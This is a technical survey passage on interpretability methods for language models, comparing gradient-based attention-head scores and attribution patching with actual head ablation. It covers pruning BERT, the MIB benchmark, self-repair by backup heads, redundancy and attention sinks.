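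## Do head scores match the effect of removing heads?

Gradient-based head scores are accurate enough to shortlist heads, but not to replace ablation. On simple tasks they find most of the heads that matter. But the scores are often wrong about how much a head matters, and they sometimes miss an important one. Rollout and attention flow don't rank heads, so the evidence comes from attention-times-gradient, ATTATTR and related methods for studying language models.

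### From link scores to head scores

Attention-times-gradient gives a head one score per link, and the simplest head score is the sum of these. With the value vectors held fixed, each derivative is g(i) · v(j)O, the gradient at the reading position times the projected value vector. For one head, the sum is

Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i,j) · ∂y/∂A(i,j) = Σᵢ g(i) · [Σⱼ A(i,j) · v(j)O] = Σᵢ g(i) · o(i)

The term in brackets is the head's projected output at position i, written o(i). The link scores therefore add up to the head's output times its gradient, summed over positions.

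In layer 2 of the toy model, the head's output at CLS is 0.66 and the gradient there is 0.5, so the head scores 0.33. In layer 1, the outputs are 1.0, 1.4 and −0.2 and the gradients are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the head scores 0.10 + 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.18. Both scores equal the effect of zeroing the head.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, arrived at the same quantity by multiplying each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 in normal use and 0 when the head is removed. The derivative of the model's output with respect to ξ, taken at ξ = 1, is the sum above. Extending that slope down to ξ = 0 gives a first-order estimate of zeroing the head. Their importance score is

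I(h) = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ(h)|

where L is the loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the correct answer.

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. Without it, a head that lowers the loss by 0.3 on half the texts and raises it by 0.3 on the rest would score zero. However, taking the absolute value also makes a harmful head score as highly as a helpful one. In their English-French translation model, removing a single encoder head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of 96 heads, and removing four of those improved it.

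They also divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. A layer with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 and a layer with scores of 0.03 and 0.04 then both get 0.6 and 0.8. The resulting scores therefore can't be used to compare the estimated effects of zeroing heads in different layers.

The identity also shows that the score retains little information about the attention pattern. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that a head focused on a few tokens and a head that spreads its attention widely can score about the same if their outputs are similar. Similar scores are correct for predicting the effect of removal, since later layers receive only the heads' outputs.

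### The highest link score

Hao and colleagues instead score a head by its single highest ATTATTR link in each text, averaged over texts. They calculate the link scores for the probability of the correct label. Taking the maximum changes the ranking in several ways:

- A head with 20 links scoring 0.05 each contributes 1.0 in total but gets 0.05. A head with one link at 0.3 and nothing else gets 0.3.
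- A head with links at +0.3 and −0.3 also gets 0.3, although the two cancel when the whole head is removed.
- A head whose links all oppose the correct label gets a score near zero or below, so it is among the first to go. The absolute value in Michel and colleagues' score would keep it.

In the toy model, the highest link scores are 0.30 in layer 2 and 0.16 in layer 1, which ranks the heads in the same order as the sums do. If the plural were the correct answer, every sign would flip. The layer 1 head would then score 0.18, for the link from CLS to "cabinets", and the layer 2 head would score 0.01. Someone who wants to preserve the plural answer would be right to remove the layer 2 head first, since zeroing it raises the plural's score by 0.33. Ranking by the absolute first-order score would instead remove that head last.

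The maximum also gives up completeness, because the highest links of a layer's heads don't add up to anything in particular.

### Pruning BERT

Hao and colleagues ranked the heads within each layer of BERT. Accuracy fell drastically when they removed the two top-scored heads from every layer. When they kept those heads, accuracy was nearly 97 percent, and the model still did well with only two heads left per layer. Ranking by average attention weight separated important heads from unimportant ones less clearly.

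The average-weight ranking may have been a weak baseline. Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so the average over a whole matrix is 1/n for every head, where n is the number of tokens. An average can distinguish heads only if it is taken over some of the weights rather than all of them.

The 97 percent figure is also surprisingly high, given that the unaltered model correctly classified 82.9 percent of MNLI's entailment cases and 92.8 percent of SST-2's positive sentences. Hao and colleagues computed the scores for the correct label. If they also chose the heads separately for each text, the choice would favor the correct answer, which might explain the figure.

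Their second test avoids this problem. They computed one ranking of all 144 heads from 200 held-out texts and removed the lowest-ranked heads first. On MNLI with 10 percent of the heads left, accuracy was about 60 percent with ATTATTR and about 40 percent with the first-order score, which is only slightly better than the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three labels. This is the largest advantage for ATTATTR that they mention, and they describe the two methods as competitive overall.

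Michel and colleagues pruned a BERT model trained on MNLI in the same way. They could remove up to 40 percent of its heads, and up to 20 percent of the translation model's heads, without a noticeable loss in performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed more.

Both papers also ranked heads by the measured drop in performance when each is removed alone, and both found this worse than the gradient-based rankings. One likely reason the estimate beats the measurement it approximates is that accuracy is coarse. On 200 texts, one changed answer moves accuracy by half a percentage point, so heads with small effects are tied or ordered by chance, while the gradient of the loss still reflects a small drop in the correct answer's probability.

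Redundancy is probably another reason. Michel and colleagues could cut any one BERT layer down to its best single head and lose less than one point of accuracy. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one changes little, so each looks dispensable even though pruning both may hurt accuracy.

Pruning curves test only the ranking of heads, so doubling or squaring every positive score leaves the curve unchanged. Also, once 90 percent of the heads are gone, the model is very different from the one that produced the scores. ATTATTR's better result at that point shows that its top 14 or so heads work better together, but not that any one of its scores is close to the effect of removing that head.

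### Attribution patching

Researchers studying language models test the estimate more directly by comparing it with actual interventions on one component at a time. They usually aim to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. Their reference experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on an altered text and measures the change in output. Patching a head is a form of ablation with a chosen replacement value.

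Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the same change from a gradient:

change in y ≈ (o′ − o) · ∂y/∂o

Here o is the head's output on the original text and o′ is its output on the altered text. Setting o′ to zero gives the negative of the summed link scores, so the first-order pruning score is attribution patching with the head's output replaced by zero.

Suppose the altered text in the toy model replaces "key" with "keys", which changes the input from 2 to −2. The layer 2 head's output at CLS then falls from 0.66 to −1.34. Attribution patching estimates a change of −2.00 × 0.5 = −1.00 in the model's output, which matches the actual fall from 0.28 to −0.72 when the head is patched. For the saturated probability used earlier, however, the estimated fall is 0.07 and the actual fall is almost 1.

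Attribution patching takes far less computation than patching each activation in a separate run, because it scores them all with two forward runs and one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues use these scores to decide which components to patch first. Scoring a component too high does little harm, because patching it exposes the mistake. A false negative, an important component with a low score, is more serious because nobody may ever check it. They found two common causes of false negatives.

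The first problem is that gradients can miss a head's effect when its attention is saturated. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change to a query or key barely moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. The altered text may still change the query or key enough to redirect the head's attention completely. The proposed fix is to recompute the softmax with the replaced query or key, then multiply the change in each attention weight by that weight's gradient. This is attention-times-gradient with the change in weight in place of the weight itself, and it takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

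The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.8, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate reflects the direct effect. The average no longer estimates the total effect, but the head is less likely to be missed.

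AtP\* combines the two remedies. The softmax correction applies only to queries and keys, so only GradDrop can improve the score for a head's output. Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less total compute than every alternative they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. The false negatives were a small minority. Most of the tests used a single pair of prompts. When the researchers averaged over many pairs, GradDrop helped less because cancellation tends to depend on the particular text.

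### How large the errors are

A method can identify the most important heads and still estimate their effects poorly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with actual patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest actual effects, divided by the range of actual effects. They also counted how many of those five heads appeared in the estimated top five.

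The tasks include supplying the right name in sentences about people such as Mary and John, continuing a range of years with a later year, and recalling a fact:

| Model and task | Error | Error after second-order correction | Top five heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% | 87.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 6.6% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 3.5% | 77.6% |
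| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 23.3% | 69.5% |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7% | 21.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 64.4% | 31.3% |

Without the correction, attribution patching (last column) found fewer than half of the five most important heads on the fact recall task. This may reflect how the texts were altered rather than the difficulty of fact recall. The name task swapped one name for another, while the other two tasks replaced a word with a random token, which can disrupt a head's output more.

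The rankings agreed better over all heads. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts. A τ of 0.72 means that about 86 percent of pairs were in the right order, but attribution patching still missed more than half of the top five heads in that case. Agreement over the full list is therefore a poor guide to agreement on the few heads that a researcher would go on to study.

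On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching placed 19 of the 20 most important heads in its top 20. It missed head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated tokens. That head had the seventh-largest actual effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the layers above the head respond. Their correction adds the next term of the approximation, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is o′ − o and H is the matrix of second derivatives. This takes one more backward pass. The corrected figures in the table come from dividing the change into five steps and applying the correction at each. A single step can overshoot. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 percent, while five steps lowered it to 18.0 percent.

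A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. For the missed head in GPT-2, the correction was 1.32 times the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

In theory, integrating the gradient while moving only one head from o to o′ should give exactly that head's patching effect if the steps are small enough. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, the method's error rose from 17.3 percent with 10 steps to 18.5 percent with 35. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the gradient and patching runs differ in some detail. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the absolute sizes of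 the errors.

Zhang and Wang also tested their own version of AtP\*, since no official code exists. It cut the error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4 to 2.9 percent. GIM, a method that changes how gradients pass through the softmax, cut it to 2.6 percent. But on the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

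### Scoring connections instead of heads

A head may matter only because one later component reads its output. Edge attribution patching therefore scores connections. A component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so patching only the connection from u to v means adding u′ − u to v's input and leaving every other input alone. The estimated effect is

(u′ − u) · ∂y/∂(input of v)

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) calls the version for whole components "node attribution patching". Each version has a variant that averages the gradient over a path, as integrated gradients does. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, feed-forward layers, input and output. Zhang and Wang scored them on 100 texts in 1.6 seconds with a single gradient and in 4.9 seconds with integrated gradients over the input.

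This variant, EAP-IG, needs little compute because it moves every component along the path at once, so the compute depends on the number of steps and not the number of heads. Moving one head at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads and 10 steps, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which adds up to about 25 days on one graphics card for a single task.

Zhang and Wang point out that moving everything together changes what the score measures. EAP-IG divides the effect of a joint change among the components, while a patching experiment changes one component and leaves the rest alone. As with ATTATTR, two heads that carry the same evidence can both score highly even though removing either one alone changes little. Using more integration steps won't reduce this disagreement, because it isn't a numerical error.

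EAP-IG can also produce false negatives, because integrated gradients can give a score of zero to something the output depends on. This happens in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* tests whether the highest-scoring parts of a model can perform a task without the rest. Its four tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, and Llama-3.1 8B.

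For each scoring method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered text and calculates

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the difference in logits between the answers to the two texts, and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does.

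Two measures summarize the results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f across circuit sizes, and higher is better. A method scores well on CPR by finding the components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. A method scores well on CMD by finding the components that reproduce the model's behavior, including those that work against the correct answer. A method should therefore rank components by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD.

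Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask did best. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the two leading attribution methods are edge attribution patching with altered texts and EAP-IG with a path over the input. As described earlier, the input path does better than a path through internal activations. Averaged over the twelve CPR results listed in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which introduced GIM, the input path scores 1.56 and the activation path 1.30.

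A high CPR doesn't always mean that circuits are faithful. The best single result in that list, 3.20, means that circuits of various sizes favored the correct answer about three times as strongly as the full model on average. Such circuits have left out parts of the model that oppose the answer. They are useful for finding what supports a behavior, but they describe the model's actual behavior poorly, and CMD would penalize them.

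Like pruning, circuit tests measure the joint effect of changing many components. When the smallest circuits are tested, more than 99 percent of the connections carry altered activations. GIM was designed for this kind of test but did poorly on the top five heads, so success at finding circuits doesn't guarantee accurate scores for single heads. *MIB* includes one model trained to implement a known circuit for the name task, which lets researchers check the selected connections directly. This is a clearer test, although such a model may be easier to analyze than an ordinary one.

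*Matryoshka attribution* later extended the benchmark to neurons and other smaller units, added four subject-verb agreement tasks and retuned the gradient-based methods. Different methods' rankings of whole components disagreed mostly about feed-forward layers, which suggests the choice of method matters less for attention heads than the overall results imply. But methods can agree because they share an error, so agreement between them doesn't replace patching.

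### Rollout and attention flow

No published study appears to have tested rollout or attention flow against head ablation. Neither is among the methods that the GIM paper lists from *MIB*. The most similar method on that list is information flow routes, which builds on ALTI's measure of how much each vector contributes to a state. Despite its name, it doesn't compute a maximum flow. It performed worse than the attribution methods.

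The gap is understandable, because standard rollout and flow average the heads of each layer, and per-head rollout can't rank them. One could score each head by leaving it out of the average and measuring how much the token scores change. But these head scores would still not account for the value vectors or the output, so a head with an unusual attention pattern could rank highest while contributing almost nothing.

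### The effect of the replacement value

Head scores and head ablation agree only if they use the same replacement for the head's output. In the toy model, ablating the layer 2 head has an effect of 0.33 if its output is replaced with zero, 0.08 if it is replaced with the head's average output, and 1.00 if it is replaced with the head's output on the text with "keys". The gradient is 0.5 in all three cases, but it is multiplied by the difference between the head's output and the replacement, which changes. Summed attention-times-gradient scores estimate the effect of replacing the output with zero. Estimating the effect of replacing it with the average requires subtracting the average from the head's output before multiplying by the gradient.

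The accuracy of the estimate also depends on what replaces the original activation. For GPT-2 on the name task, Zhang and Wang report a median error of 13.2 percent when the replacement is zero and 4.9 percent when it is an activation from another prompt. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, the errors are 19.2 and 17.0 percent. For Pythia-410M on names, the error is lower with zero, at 9.4 percent, than with another prompt, at 13.3 percent. Replacing an activation with zero is often, but not always, a larger change than replacing it with a real one.

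Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) compared zero and mean ablation in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They selected heads that support the correct label in sentiment classification, using a method that separates each head's average output from the part that varies with the text. On average, they selected 63 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 53 of the 672 in Llama-3.2-3B. For comparison, they took three other groups of the same size: heads with strongly negative scores, heads with scores near zero, and heads chosen at random from outside the selection.

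They tested each group in two ways, by keeping only those heads and by removing only those heads. The averages over Indonesian and four related languages, as percentages of the full model's accuracy, are:

| Model and heads | Accuracy kept by these heads alone: mean / zero ablation of the rest | Accuracy lost without these heads: mean / zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, selected | 89 / 57 | 37 / 35 |
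| 1B, negative scores | 60 / 47 | 1 / 8 |
| 1B, scores near zero | 61 / 44 | 3 / 4 |
| 1B, random others | 62 / 55 | 14 / 19 |
| 3B, selected | 91 / 64 | 30 / 16 |
| 3B, negative scores | 61 / 52 | 14 / 9 |
| 3B, scores near zero | 62 / 70 | 6 / 6 |
| 3B, random others | 62 / 52 | 3 / −2 |

Removing the selected heads does the most damage in both models with either mean or zero ablation, so the main finding holds for both methods. However, the size of the effect depends on the method. In the larger model, the loss is 30 percent with mean ablation and 16 percent with zero ablation, although zero ablation is often described as the harsher test.

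The order of the weaker groups is less stable. In the smaller model, heads with negative scores appear to matter less than heads with near-zero scores under mean ablation, but more under zero ablation.

Keeping only the selected heads is a much larger intervention than removing them, since it replaces around 90 percent of all heads. With mean ablation in the larger model, the selected heads alone preserve 91 percent of the accuracy and the heads with scores near zero preserve 62 percent. With zero ablation, the order reverses, and the selected heads preserve 64 percent while the near-zero heads preserve 70 percent. Nur'aini and colleagues give more weight to the accuracy lost when heads are removed, because a group can preserve accuracy without being necessary for it.

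With three possible labels, guessing is right about a third of the time. The unaltered smaller model was right 39 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the language, when it generated its own answers. Guessing would therefore preserve around 60 percent of its accuracy on average, so the comparison groups' similar figures may reflect no real ability.

The mean-ablation results probably also make the selected heads look more important than they are. Nur'aini and colleagues trimmed their selection by repeatedly dropping heads and checking the effect on accuracy under mean ablation, so the remaining heads had already passed a version of the test. Zero ablation wasn't used in the selection, so the losses of 35 and 16 percent it produced are more independent evidence that these heads matter.

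## Why a score and an ablation can disagree

A head score and a head ablation can disagree even when both use the same replacement value. Rollout and flow overstate the importance of positions that receive heavy attention but pass on almost no information. Ablation understates a head's importance if other components compensate for its loss. Sometimes both numbers are correct but measure the effects of different interventions.

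### Softmax redistribution

Attention-times-gradient estimates link zeroing, not link masking, which hands the blocked weight to other positions. In layer 2 of the toy model, masking each of CLS's links in turn gives:

| Masked link | New weights on "key", "cabinets", CLS | New output | Effect of masking | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To "key" | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.00 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
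| To "cabinets" | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| To CLS | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

The sign for "cabinets" flips because most of the freed weight moves to "key", whose state is much higher.

Neither number is wrong, and the gradients that estimate zeroing can also estimate masking. Let a(j) be the attention weight on position j, g(j) the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and ḡ the average of the derivatives, weighted by attention. The derivative with respect to the query-key score q(j), which enters the softmax, is

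∂y/∂q(j) = a(j) · (g(j) − ḡ)

Dividing this by 1 − a(j) gives the effect of masking. The result is exact if the output is linear in the row's weights and approximate otherwise. For "key", the effect is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.33)/0.6 = 0.28. Anyone comparing attention-times-gradient with masking should make this correction before concluding that the gradients are unfaithful.

Masking has a weakness too: when applied to one link at a time, it can miss links that matter. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on values of 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two links leaves the output at 1, because all the weight moves to the other, but masking both lowers it to 0. The derivative with respect to either query-key score is also zero, so a gradient that passes through the queries and keys misses both links too. Link zeroing and attention-times-gradient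 give each link 0.5, so they avoid this problem, at least within that layer. In lower layers, their gradients pass through the queries and keys of the layers above and can run into the same problem.

To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues looked for attention rows in which several positions contribute to the output. They masked the two largest scores separately and together, holding the rest of the model fixed so that nothing else could compensate. In Llama-3.2 1B, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the joint effect consistently exceeded the sum of the separate effects. This can also happen when the positions don't carry duplicate information. In the toy model, masking "key" and "cabinets" together lowers the output by 0.38, while the separate effects sum to 0.13, even though the two positions carry quite different values.

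### How GIM changes the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's forward run alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes each softmax at a temperature of 2, which means halving the query-key scores first and so evens out the weights.
- It treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: attention weights and values, queries and keys, and the two branches of a feed-forward layer.

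LibraGrad also freezes the normalization divisor and halves the feed-forward gradients, but raising the softmax temperature is new. Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, again on values of 1, 1 and 0. The derivative for either large score is 0.49 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.010. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the same formula gives 0.042 (or 0.021 if the backward pass also divides by the temperature). The derivative grows because more weight falls on the position with value 0, but it is still far below 0.98, the effect of masking both links.

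Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using six datasets that covered question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They replaced tokens with a space, one after another, and measured the average fall in the output as a share of its original value. When they removed the top-ranked tokens first on FEVER, the average fall was 0.58 for GIM, 0.38 for integrated gradients and 0.34 for input times gradient. When they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first, where a smaller fall is better, it was 0.28 for GIM, 0.46 for integrated gradients and 0.58 for input times gradient.

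AttnLRP, which already used the halving rule, did about as well as GIM. On the five models with results for both methods, removing the top tokens first on FEVER gave falls of 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.65 for GIM. Removing the lowest tokens first gave falls of 0.40 for AttnLRP and 0.38 for GIM. Edin and colleagues report that the softmax change helped most models but sometimes hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. They also acknowledge they can't show that the gains come from correcting for redistribution.

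GIM's design explains why it could do well here and in circuit tests but poorly on the top five heads in Zhang and Wang's comparison. It gives credit to components that have little effect when removed individually. This helps GIM in tests that remove many components, because they eventually remove every copy of the information, but hurts it in tests that patch one head at a time.

### Backup components and normalization

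Components in later layers can also compensate for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair by comparing the head's direct and total effects on the correct token's logit. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit falls when they ablate the head and let the rest of the model's activations change. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the total effect is only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

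Later layers can make up for much of what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together offset about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the response. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't be the cause because the model was trained without it.

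Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text in several model families, but it was far less regular. The loss of the same head might be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair needs no other head or neuron. If removing a head makes the state smaller, layer normalization divides it by less and everything that remains counts for more. With S and S′ as the divisor before and after ablation,

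change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablating the head lowers the divisor from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss.

Ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, reduced the normalization divisor in 91 percent of cases with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. On average across many heads, normalization offset about 30 percent of the direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda present this figure only as a rough indication.

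A gradient score can still match an ablation when later components compensate for a head. If a later component always cancels 70 percent of what a head writes, a head with a direct effect of 1 has a total effect of 0.3. Its gradient score is also 0.3, because the gradient includes the later component's response. The score and the ablation differ only if that response isn't proportional to the change in the head's output, as when a component stays inactive until the head is removed.

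### Standing opposition or dormant backups?

Researchers disagree about whether self-repair is proportional. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

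For 68 of the 81 components that these neurons could influence, the contribution changed roughly linearly. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. Lines fitted at three points predicted the values in between reasonably well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On this account, ablation reduces opposition that already existed. However, the response leveled off once the change went beyond a full swap. The proportion of counterweights may also not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth.

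*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar opposition without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers on average wrote partly opposite vectors, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions). When the researchers scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. But they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backup heads.

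Those backup heads belong to the name task, in which three heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the gap between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

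Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if one looks only at each head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. Their remedy is to measure every candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. They scored rankings by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head comes above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance:

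| Ranking of heads | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for connections (EAP-IG) | 0.58 |
| Single ablation | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 0.65 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.67 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.94 |

The gain depends on removing the right heads. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40. Gradients also work if they come from both conditions. Comparing attribution patching with and without the name movers gave 0.94. So the problem is less the use of gradients than looking only at the intact model. But a researcher has to know beforehand which heads to remove.

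No single explanation easily fits these results. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task behave as counterweights, which would make them active in the intact model, whereas Gong and colleagues treat the backups as dormant. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads copy names on other texts even when nothing is ablated, so "backup" may describe their role in this task rather than a fixed function.

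*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two kinds of response in GPT-2 XL. Ablating ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the answer less and 0.51 from other components that contributed more to it. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that depend on the model and task. The repair also appeared when the heads in another model were stored at low numerical precision instead of being zeroed, so deletion isn't its only cause.

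### Redundant tokens and heads

Redundancy, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky hold against leave-one-out scores, needs no special backup mechanism. Suppose an output of 1 depends on two parts, which may be tokens or heads, and falls to 0 without both:

| How the output depends on the parts | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
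| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing one part at a time makes redundant parts look useless, because the output survives as long as one of them remains. When two parts are both needed, removing either one eliminates the output, so each gets full credit and the output is counted twice. Shapley averaging, which averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added, divides the output fairly in both cases.

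But the Shapley column is identical in all three rows, so it can't show whether the parts are redundant. The difference between the effect of joint removal and the sum of the single-removal effects can, since it is +1 in the first row, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. A token's Shapley value also shrinks as more copies of it are added. Ten tokens that could each determine the answer alone get 0.1 each, the same as ten tokens that each contribute a tenth of it.

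Removing every possible group of heads in turn is practical only for small groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads but about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, and an exact Shapley calculation would have to cover every set. Researchers instead sample sets at random or, like Gong and colleagues, fix one group and test the other heads against it.

How much credit a redundant component deserves depends partly on how credit is defined. Edin and colleagues use an example from philosophy, a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot, either shot alone would have killed the prisoner, and both soldiers are responsible. They would therefore give full credit to every component that contributed in the original run, and none to a component that starts contributing only after an ablation. This rule is sensible for explaining a particular answer but wrong for removing an ability from a model, because the dormant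 backups would preserve the ability.

### Attention sinks

When a score and an ablation disagree about an attention sink, the score is at fault. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, whose value is 0.01, and 0.1 on a word whose value is 1. The head's output is 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, so more than 90 percent of it comes from the word. Rollout and attention flow use only the attention weights, so they score the first token nine times as high as the word.

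Rollout then compounds the error from layer to layer. Under a causal mask, the first position keeps everything it receives. If every other position gives it a share s of its attention in each of L layers, and the residual connection halves that share, the first token's rollout score at any later position is

1 − (1 − s/2)ᴸ

If every later token gives a share s of its attention to the first token in each of 12 layers, rollout gives the first token a score of 0.72 for s = 0.2 and 0.97 for s = 0.5, whatever the value vectors contain. Attention flow treats the large attention weights into this sink as high-capacity edges, which also favors the first token, although that token can score highly in attention flow even without a sink.

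Attention sinks in real models pass on little to other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found this for separators, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found it for first tokens. Neither study measured how much better rollout would match token removal if sinks were excluded, so we don't know how much they contribute to rollout's poor results.

Ablating a sink can also be misleading. In the example, zeroing the link to the first token lowers the output by only 0.009, but masking it moves all the attention to the word and raises the output from 0.109 to 1. The sink carries almost no information, but the head relies on it to absorb unused attention. A large effect from blocking the first token therefore wouldn't confirm rollout's high score for it, because the effect would come from moving attention to the word rather than from losing information in the first token.

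### Unnatural states

Ablating a part can also do damage unrelated to its normal function. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation may produce activations that no input could, and that training did not prepare the model to handle them. The normalization result convinced them that part of self-repair, which they had first thought purposeful, is a by-product of how ablation changes the size of the state. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which distorts this size most, or holding the normalization divisor fixed.

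Blanking tokens carries a similar risk. But an ablation can be damaging without being unnatural, and using a realistic replacement doesn't guarantee a comparable test. Ahmad and colleagues make this point by placing replacements on a single scale, with the component's original value at one end and its value on an opposite text at the other. The positions of zero and the average on this scale depend on the data.

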